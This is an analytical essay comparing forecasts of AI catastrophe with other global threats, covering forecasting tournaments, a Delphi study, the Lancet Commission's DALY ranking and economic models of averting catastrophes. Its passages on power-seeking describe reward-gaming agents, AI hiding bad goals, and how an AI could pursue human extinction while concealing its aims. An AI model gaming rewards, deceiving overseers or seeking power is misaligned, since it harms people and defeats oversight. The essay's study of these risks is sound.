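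The experts' 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the panels had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. AI's rank among the risks has changed, however. In 2022, AI accounted for about a quarter of the superforecasters' total risk of catastrophe. The medians of the 2026 experts, most of whom work on AI, make it about half. That share would put AI first even at the threshold where nuclear war used to lead, unless one other danger makes up nearly all the rest.

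AI's share of the risk also depends on how forecasters classify mixed cases. In a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, and those who gave it the largest share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to disaster. If a faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war, the deaths could be counted under both AI and nuclear war, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

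The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were also trained on human writing about AI risk, so their median isn't independent of the human estimates.

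### The Delphi study and its headlines

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold, and its figures are often misunderstood. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts answered the same questions anonymously, and they saw one another's ratings and reasons before answering again. For each of 24 AI risks, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

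"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

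A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity, roughly 1/830 of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, which may not be equally bad. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

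The 24 risks also overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI event that killed just 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031 at no more than one in four. Both studies can be right only if many of the Delphi risks are the same events under different names, or if much of the expected harm is intangible.

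Press coverage left out most of this. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five scientists thinks AI could develop dangerous capabilities. This misreports an average probability of 21.5% as a share of scientists. The average would be the same if every expert on the panel had answered 21.5%.

A worse error was the claim that AI experts had found a 10% chance of human extinction within the decade. Prideaux points out that the study never measured the chance of extinction. Hubinger's personal estimate also combines 10% with a decade, which may have added to the confusion. Saeri and colleagues' introduction mentions the tournament's 3% extinction figure, but that was the AI experts' median for the whole century. The superforecasters' median was an eighth of that.

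### Why the numbers differ so much

Hadshar and the institute collected estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction or existential catastrophe by 2120. They range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the share who put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

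The estimates also cover different time spans. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for a decade, while the tournament experts' 3% is for 78 years. Spread evenly over those periods, Hubinger's estimate comes to more than 1% a year and the experts' to about 0.04%, so his is more than 25 times as high.

A bigger reason is the lack of past cases. Estimates tend to agree when there is a record to draw on. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the human genus to calculate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about 0.01% a century. Ord's figure for natural disasters is 0.01% and the superforecasters' is 0.004%. The gap is much wider for AI, where Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters', and for engineered pandemics, where it is 330 times theirs. Nuclear war is an exception, because Ord and the superforecasters nearly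 agree although no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The tournament's participants disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be and how to estimate a base rate from so few events, so the agreement may be partly luck.

People tend to keep their initial opinions when there is no track record to check them against. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but that after four months neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The institute then brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. These estimates exclude some forms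 of AI doom, because existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

The superforecasters and experts disagree partly about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. When the deadline for extinction was moved to 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to little more than twofold.

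The results also depend on who takes part, and these panels are not random samples of everyone who might have a useful opinion. People who work on AI safety were often worried about AI before they chose the job, and people who think the subject is silly are unlikely to spend months discussing it. Superforecasters may instead underestimate the risk, since they earn their reputations on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right.

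Nobody can yet check forecasts for dates after 2030, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. By this measure, the best fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088% and the best fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians. Better forecasters may worry less, or the top superforecasters may simply know what their friends think, since they belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay by someone who normally trusts aggregate forecasts, concludes that none of those for existential risk looks reliable, partly because there is no good data on who can predict the distant future.

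### Measured harm and inferred harm

Prideaux finds the exercise galling. She writes that critics have for decades made climate scientists meet ever higher standards of proof, yet people accepted a panel's guesses about AI almost at once. People find a million deaths or $100 billion in losses apocalyptic when AI is the cause, but treat the same harm from climate change as evidence of a problem still under debate.

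She has a point, and the Delphi study's scale strengthens it. Prideaux cites research that estimates the losses due to climate change at hundreds of billions of dollars, and another study that attributes 96,893 deaths in one year to one of its effects. The financial losses alone already make climate change catastrophic by the Delphi study's threshold. An expert estimating the probability of a climate catastrophe in the next five years would have to put it close to 100%, compared with 21.5% for the worst of the AI risks.

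The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity killed within five years, means about 166 million deaths a year, some 1,700 times the toll Prideaux cites. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at only 0.1%. Luke Kemp and colleagues have objected that scientists have barely explored the worst cases, including warming that sets off famine and war. A climate catastrophe on that scale would be as unprecedented as an AI one, and estimates of its likelihood would also depend on inference.

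The natural reply to Prideaux is that no unprecedented disaster leaves a record beforehand. In July 1945 nuclear weapons had never killed anyone in war, and governments that prepared only for measured harms would have ignored the bomb. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI doom for lack of casualties. But it applies equally to every imaginable disaster, including many that will never happen, so any particular probability has to be justified by an account of how the disaster would unfold.

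### Whether AI would seek power

The most detailed such account comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the steps before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but look attractive anyway (40%).
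4. Some of the bad systems will seek power in ways that do serious damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The probabilities of the first four steps multiply to about 14%. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, so he must have given the last two steps a joint probability of somewhat under 40%. He later raised the total to more than 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, lowering step 3 alone from 40% to 10% cuts the original 5% total to little more than 1%.

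In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad disputes steps 3 and 4. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He replies that an agent won't necessarily seek something just because it is useful. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for doom holds only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

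Engineers sometimes give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. In one experiment, an agent whose reward depended on seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but thinks they come from very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. He also argues that theorems purporting to show that most goals favour keeping options open don't establish the extreme version of the claim about power-seeking.

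The weakest part of Thorstad's case is the conversation with GPT-4o. A model can describe the right thing to do and then do something else, and he notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. You would therefore expect a reassuring answer from both a well-behaved system and a deceptive one. Still, he has shown that the step from "power is useful" to "AI will take all of it" still needs an argument. His critique doesn't address routes to doom that don't require an AI that seeks power, such as gradual disempowerment or a deliberate attack by people using AI.

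### Whether AI could kill everyone

While Carlsmith's argument mostly concerns an AI's motives, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined how an AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

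- Nuclear weapons failed the test. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100%. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
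- Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic made each year.

An AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but that the possibility isn't absurd. He and his colleagues doubt the value of probability forecasts for policy.

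This is useful evidence that losing control of AI would not automatically lead to extinction. But it covers only three known methods, and a system much cleverer than the analysts might find another. We also learn little from it about forms of AI doom that leave people alive.

### What the record on AI progress can settle

People who expect doom can point out that sceptical forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

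*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd includes himself among those who expected too little.

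The superforecasters' 0.38% is probably too low too, but we can't tell from the record by how much. The chance of AI doom is the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then ends in doom, and errors about progress affect the first number. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%. The 2026 experts' estimate for a tenth of humanity dying rises from 5% to 10% if progress is rapid. Both figures are still far below Hubinger's estimate.

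The second number depends on how AI systems behave and how people respond. The speed of AI progress has mixed effects on both. Forecasters on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

Participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The experts were also no more accurate overall than the superforecasters. They did worse on green technology, for example, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The company leaders judged the speed of AI very well, but no one has been able to score them on a catastrophe.

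### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. For example, Ord could put the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000 because astronomers have mapped asteroid orbits. AI extinction has no similar cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a percentage adds no evidence. Harford (2026) makes the same complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, asking "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?"

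Testing such judgements would take an impractical number of cases. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of rare disaster a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%. If a hundred independent opportunities pass without a disaster, the second forecaster looks wrong, because a run like that would happen only about 5% of the time if the chance were really 3%, compared with 68% of the time if it were 0.38%. Humanity has only one arrival of advanced AI to observe, and if it causes extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

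People who refuse to name a number still have to judge the risk, though. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were close to zero. If everyone died, the sceptical group's 0.12% would mean about ten million expected deaths at today's population, and the worried group's 20% would mean 1.7 billion. Either would justify serious work on AI. But the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe means at least 33 million expected deaths, which is more than three times the sceptics' figure for AI but only a fiftieth of the worried group's. The estimates are good enough to count AI among the major dangers, but too uncertain to rank it against the others.

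Kapoor and Narayanan recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Vermeer's suggestions mostly fit that description: fewer nuclear weapons, controls on powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and AI safety research that also reduces smaller harms. A pause in AI development, such as Sanders has proposed, is a harder case because it would give up or delay large benefits, which is why Vermeer opposes shutting AI down. People could reasonably disagree about whether a pause is worth that loss, depending on whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 0.12%.

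## Ranking unlike threats on one scale, and why a ranking is not a budget

The most ambitious attempt to rank AI against other dangers came on 11 October 2026, when the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), chaired the Commission with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. They and several dozen other experts examined hundreds of possible threats and put 17 of them, from AI to smoking, on a single scale.

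### Years of healthy life

The scale uses disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. If a person who would have lived to 80 in good health dies at 40, that counts as 40 DALYs. Ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one for 2025 to 2100. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the measure is the difference between the two, roughly the loss that policy could still prevent. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) puts the difference between them at 1.89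 billion DALYs.

The Commission arranged its results as a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear war are at the top because they have "extinction potential". Below them are 15 threats with more than a billion avoidable DALYs each, and below those are smaller causes of ill health. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists all 15. Obesity leads with 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The others include smoking, air pollution, poor mental health, natural pandemics, conventional war and the collapse of foreign aid for health. Anderson quotes Kanem as explaining that the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive", which is why obesity and poor schooling are on the same list as nuclear war.

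AI is in the top tier of the pyramid, but its avoidable burden is 10.4 billion DALYs, less than half of obesity's. The tiers depend on the worst a threat could do, while the DALY figure for AI also depends on how likely that is. Campaigners could therefore truthfully cite the Commission to argue either that AI is one of the two gravest threats to humanity or that obesity matters more than twice as much.

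### What the list leaves out

The Commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone, because they are very unlikely to do so by 2100. It excluded mirror bacteria because nobody has made them yet and it is too early to put a number on the danger. It also left out plastics, pesticides and heavy metals because the data weren't good enough. These are sensible decisions for researchers who need numbers, but they mean a threat can be missing either because it is small or because nobody can measure it.

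The list also changed during the work. When IHME (2022) announced the Commission, it named "demographic changes and inverted population pyramids" among the threats to examine and did not mention AI. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview from before the launch, describes AI as a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account. The final report places AI in the top tier, and its 17 threats include only one aspect of demographic change, unhealthy ageing.

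Falling birth rates would count as an improvement on this scale. Part of the 16.1 billion DALYs for education comes from slower population growth, since people who are never born never fall ill. Anyone who thinks that shrinking populations endanger civilisation would count the same change as a loss, and the Commission's choice of measure does not refute that view.

The name "malicious AI" is misleading too, because the category covers more than people using AI to do harm. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes a passage from the report that lists routes to disaster, including engineered diseases, attacks on governments and financial systems, and "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The last of these is the kind of disaster that Hubinger and Coxon had in mind.

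The Commission's AI category includes biological weapons that people design with AI's help, while its pandemic category covers only natural pandemics. The 2022 tournament had a separate question about engineered pandemics, so AI can rank differently in the two even if the danger is the same.

Like a count of deaths, the scale misses an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive and healthy.

### Testing AI's place

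A rough calculation shows how much AI's rank depends on the chance of extinction. If AI killed all 8.2 billion people now alive and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 328 billion DALYs. That is a third more than the 246 billion the Commission expects the world to lose to all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Multiplying the 328 billion by the chance of extinction gives an expected loss to compare with the Commission's figures.

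According to the Commission's report, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. The table also includes Hubinger's 10%, although his figure was for a decade.

| Threat | Avoidable loss (billions of DALYs) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at a 10% chance of extinction | 32.8 | Illustration |
| Obesity | 23.1 | Lancet Commission |
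| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | Lancet Commission |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | Lancet Commission |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 | Lancet Commission |
| AI, at a 3% chance of extinction | 9.8 | Illustration |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 | Lancet Commission |
| Climate change | 1.89 | Lancet Commission |
| AI, at a 0.4% chance of extinction | 1.3 | Illustration |

AI ranks above obesity if the chance of extinction is at least about 7%. At the superforecasters' odds, it ranks below climate change and barely exceeds the billion-DALY threshold. AI could therefore rank anywhere from first to last among these threats, depending on whose estimate one believes. A reporting error can also change the ranking. Cribb writes that experts collectively put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, which would place AI above obesity, but Anderson found figures of 0.4% and 3% in the report.

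The illustration depends on several assumptions.

- It counts only people alive today. Giving much weight to future generations would put AI far ahead at any of these odds.
- It assumes that people could remove the whole risk. Even at 10%, AI beats obesity only if policy can remove at least 70% of the danger.
- It ignores AI disasters that leave survivors. The tournament's forecasts for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would raise the superforecasters' figure from 1.3 to about 1.9 billion DALYs, and the specialists' from 9.8 to about 12.8 billion, if each such disaster killed exactly a tenth.
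- It assumes that each death costs 40 years. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear war would avoid 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs in expectation, or about 70 DALYs per death, perhaps because survivors would also suffer years of hunger and illness. At 70 years each, AI would overtake obesity at a 4% chance of extinction.

The Commission's own figure of 10.4 billion corresponds to a chance of extinction of a little over 3% if each person loses 40 years of life, or 1.8% if each loses 70. Both percentages are closer to the specialists' estimate than to the superforecasters', but they are probably too high, because some of the 10.4 billion may come from smaller disasters. The Commission called its conclusion about the two extinction threats "tenuous". It had slightly more evidence for nuclear war, since it found records of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls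 between 1948 and 2010.

The figures for obesity and AI also don't seem to measure quite the same thing. Europa Press describes the obesity figure as the gap between two plausible futures, while the figures for AI and nuclear war factor in how likely the disaster is. If the Commission had treated AI like obesity, with extinction as the worst plausible future, the gap would have been about 328 billion DALYs. If it had instead counted only a quarter of obesity's gap, on the grounds that the worst future was unlikely, obesity would have come to about 5.8 billion and fallen below AI.

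The climate figure is hard to compare for another reason. Current policies point to warming between 1.8°C and 4.4°C, so part of the gap is harm the world may already have avoided. But the 1.89 billion covers only direct harm researchers can measure now, such as deaths from heat and air pollution. It excludes displacement, drought and effects on mental health, and it stops in 2100, although the losses would keep growing. According to Cribb, the Commission sees climate change as a possible cause of extinction only in later centuries, so the same cut-off keeps it out of the top tier.

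### Other lists, other orders

Two other groups listed global dangers for different purposes, and AI looks different on each list. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers five risks. Much of the foundation's work concerns how countries can manage such risks together. RAND (2024) assessed six risks for the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

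| Danger | Lancet Commission | Global Challenges Foundation | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Misuse and loss of control | Only in military decisions | Use and development of AI in general |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, with other weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Only sudden and severe changes |
| Pandemics | Natural ones, with AI-designed weapons under AI | No separate entry | Natural and engineered |
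| Asteroids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | No | No | Yes |
| Collapse of biodiversity | No | Yes | No |
| Obesity, smoking, poor schooling | Yes | No | No |

Much of the variation comes from the lists' different purposes. An emergency agency has to prepare for sudden disasters, so supervolcanoes belong on its list but obesity doesn't. The foundation hopes for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and listing AI in military decisions fits that aim. The foundation's omission of an AI takeover doesn't mean that its contributors examined the danger and found it small.

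Unlike the Commission, RAND's analysts estimated the likelihood and consequences of each threat only "where feasible", and otherwise described what causes the risk and what remains uncertain. This leaves anyone who has to set priorities without a complete ranking, but it avoids treating a guess about AI as if it were as reliable as a forecast about blood pressure.

So a threat's presence on several lists is weak evidence that it deserves priority. Asteroids are on two of these three lists, although astronomers have found most of the large ones. The Commission left them out for reasons the other two groups would probably accept.

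### Why the gaps don't add up to a plan

The gap between the best and worst futures shows only how much health is at stake, although according to Europa Press it is supposed to show leaders where investment and innovation could do the most. If saving a year of healthy life from obesity costs ten times as much as saving one from smoking, a government with a fixed budget should start with smoking, even if obesity has a much larger gap.

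The gaps also overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, so a country that eliminated obesity would also eliminate much of its high blood pressure. Dockrill warns against adding up the Commission's totals for this reason. A similar problem affects very expensive attempts to prevent catastrophes, even if the catastrophes are unrelated.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, start with a simple case. Two catastrophes are certain to strike on a known date unless society averts them, and each would halve the world's consumption, meaning everything people buy and use. If society averts neither, people will be left with a quarter of what they consume now. Society can avert either one by giving up a share of its consumption both today and on that date.

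How much it should be willing to give up depends on risk aversion, a number that describes how much more an extra dollar matters to people when they are poorer. At a risk aversion of 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. The most that society would then pay is as follows:

- 33% of consumption to avert one catastrophe, if there were no other.
- 40% to avert one catastrophe if the other is still coming, because people will be poorer and what they save will matter more.
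- 60% to avert both, which is less than twice 40%, because a society that has already given up so much finds each further sacrifice more painful.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the usual test, since its 40% benefit exceeds its 35% cost. But on Martin and Pindyck's measure of welfare, where higher is better, averting neither scores −5, averting both scores −4.73 and averting just one scores −4.62. Society should therefore let one catastrophe happen, even though averting either would be worth the money on its own.

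Their full model has many kinds of catastrophe, which can strike repeatedly and at random. For each kind, let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert it alone, with the others still threatening, and let τ be the share that averting it would actually cost. At a risk aversion of 2, the benefit from averting it is b = 1/(1 − w) − 1. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

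(1 + b₁ + b₂ + …) × (1 − τ₁) × (1 − τ₂) × …

The benefits add, but the costs compound because each new project takes its share from whatever consumption is left. A result of 1.10 is as good as a permanent 10% rise in consumption. For a different risk aversion η, each (1 − w) and (1 − τ) is raised to the power η − 1.

Suppose there are five equally serious threats. Society would pay 20% of consumption to avert any one of them, and the cost is 12%. Then b is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, and the formula gives these results:

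| Threats averted | Benefit term | Share of consumption left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 88.0% | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 77.4% | 1.162 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 68.1% | 1.193 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 1.199 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 52.8% | 1.187 |

Averting four of the five threats is better than averting all five. The fifth is as dangerous as the others and costs the same to avert, but by then society has given up so much that giving up another 12% would do more harm than averting the threat would do good. This doesn't show up in a ranking, because all five threats are tied.

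### What this means for putting AI first

Dealing with AI and then deciding what to do about everything else is a natural way to apply "AI first", but it can fail. Martin and Pindyck describe the general approach of averting the most serious catastrophe before considering the others as "intuitive and plausible—and wrong". In an invented example, society would pay half of its consumption to avert AI doom and a third to avert either nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Averting AI doom costs 35% of consumption, and averting each of the others costs 15%.

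| What society averts | Result |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war only | 1.275 |
| AI doom only | 1.300 |
| AI doom and nuclear war | 1.381 |
| All three | 1.409 |
| Nuclear war and the pandemic | 1.445 |

If society could afford only one project, it should choose AI. It would then be right to avert nuclear war and the pandemic as well. But it would have done better to avert only nuclear war and the pandemic. Someone who starts with AI and considers only what to add will never find this best combination, because it leaves AI out.

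Averting AI doom is the expensive project in this example, but it could equally have been averting nuclear war. If averting AI doom cost less than a third of consumption, averting all three threats would be best. AI's place in a good plan therefore depends on what it would cost to deal with AI and with the other threats, as well as on how bad and how likely AI doom is.

These effects matter only when the costs are large. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost about 0.1% of American GDP a year. If threats like those in the five-threat example each cost 0.1% of consumption to avert, it would be worth averting nearly a thousand of them. At that price, governments can easily afford both AI safety research and vaccines, although they might still lack the experts or the political will. They would have to make harder choices about measures that could cost several per cent of consumption,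 such as a long worldwide pause in AI development or a very rapid end to fossil fuels.

It is also a reason for caution about the largest sums economists have justified for AI. Jones's 29.5% of GDP and the 10% or more of consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model come from analyses of AI that leave out other catastrophes of similar size. The same method could probably produce large percentages for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Society could not pay all of them, and the right amount for each would depend on what it was already spending on the rest.

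However, the model does not fit extinction well, because its catastrophes reduce people's consumption but leave them alive. If extinction counts as a 100% loss, the formula implies that a society with a risk aversion of 2 would pay everything it has to avoid even the smallest chance of it, which is the problem of fanaticism again. To get a sensible figure for AI doom, economists have to put a finite value on lives, as Jones did.

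Extinction also reverses one of the model's results. Martin and Pindyck found that other dangers make it more worthwhile to avert a given catastrophe, as long as risk aversion is above 1. In Thorstad's model, other dangers make it less worthwhile to prevent extinction. Both can be right, because a high risk of nuclear war makes it more worthwhile to prevent an AI disaster that would leave people poor, but less worthwhile to prevent one that would kill everyone.

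Martin and Pindyck call their contribution "largely theoretical" and say very little is known about the likelihood and cost of such catastrophes. But their framework can also handle catastrophes that are related to one another. They suggest, for example, that measures against nuclear terrorism might also help prevent bioterrorism. Similarly, companies that check orders for synthetic DNA could stop both a terrorist working alone and one helped by an AI system.

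Such measures can be much better value than a ranking of threats suggests. If one measure costing 12% of consumption averted two of the five threats in the earlier example, the result would be 1.32, which is better than averting any number of them separately. The Commission mostly recommended measures of this kind. It asked for health systems that are ready for many threats, much more investment in breakthrough technology, and a permanent monitor to keep the estimates up to date, rather than telling governments to begin with obesity or AI.

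## Where extra attention and money would do the most good

Donors and governments usually have to decide where to put the next million dollars, or the next month of an official's time, given what others are already doing. The largest danger may be a poor choice, because others may already fund the best work on it or because nobody knows what would help.

### Three ratios

One common way to make the choice began at Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula that combines neglectedness and tractability with scale, meaning the good that solving the problem would do. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the three as ratios:

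(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose danger A will kill ten million people unless someone prevents it, and danger B will kill one million. The world spends $10 billion a year on A and $100 million on B. Doubling the spending on either danger would save 1% of the lives at stake. A donor has $1 million to give.

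| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tractability: share solved by a 1% rise in spending | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Neglectedness: rise in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 10 | 100 |

Suppose problem B is a tenth as big as problem A, and the world spends $10 billion a year on A and $100 million on B. If every doubling of spending solves the same share of either problem, a donation that saves ten people when spent on A saves 100 when spent on B. Each extra million does less as spending on B grows, so once that spending reaches $1 billion a year, the same donation saves ten people whichever problem it goes to.

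The answer also depends on how broadly people define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, scores better than global health as a whole. Comparing "loss of control to AI" with "climate change" therefore favours AI. A fairer comparison would use an equally narrow climate problem, such as breeding crops that survive extreme heat.

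Low spending can also be a sign that little can be done. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. *Against neglectedness* argues that a lack of spending is much weaker evidence than even a brief look at the problem itself.

### What people already spend

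The available figures count very different things.

| Danger | What the figure counts | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Private grants for AI safety | About $550 million | 2025 |
| AI | Private grants for AI safety | About $1.8 billion expected | 2026 |
| Climate change | All investment in cutting emissions or adapting | $2.1 trillion (estimate) | 2025 |
| Climate change | Charitable giving to cut emissions | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 |
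| Pandemics | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | $65 million | 2025 |
| Pandemics | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | Over $150 million so far | 2026 |
| Nuclear war | The US Energy Department's nonproliferation programme | Roughly $2.4 billion | 2025 |
| Nuclear war | Private grants for nuclear security | Roughly $30–50 million | Early 2020s |

The AI totals are sums of the entries in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list of eleven funders. Many entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

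The $2.1 trillion for climate change comes from Climate Policy Initiative (2026). Most of it is investment that people expect to pay off, and in 2024 it included $332 billion of household spending on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Comparing it with AI research grants is therefore a poor way to show that the world neglects AI. Charitable giving for climate is a closer match. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates this giving, which was 20 to 35 times as large as private giving to AI safety in 2025, but only about 7 to 10 times as large as what AI funders expect to give in 2026.

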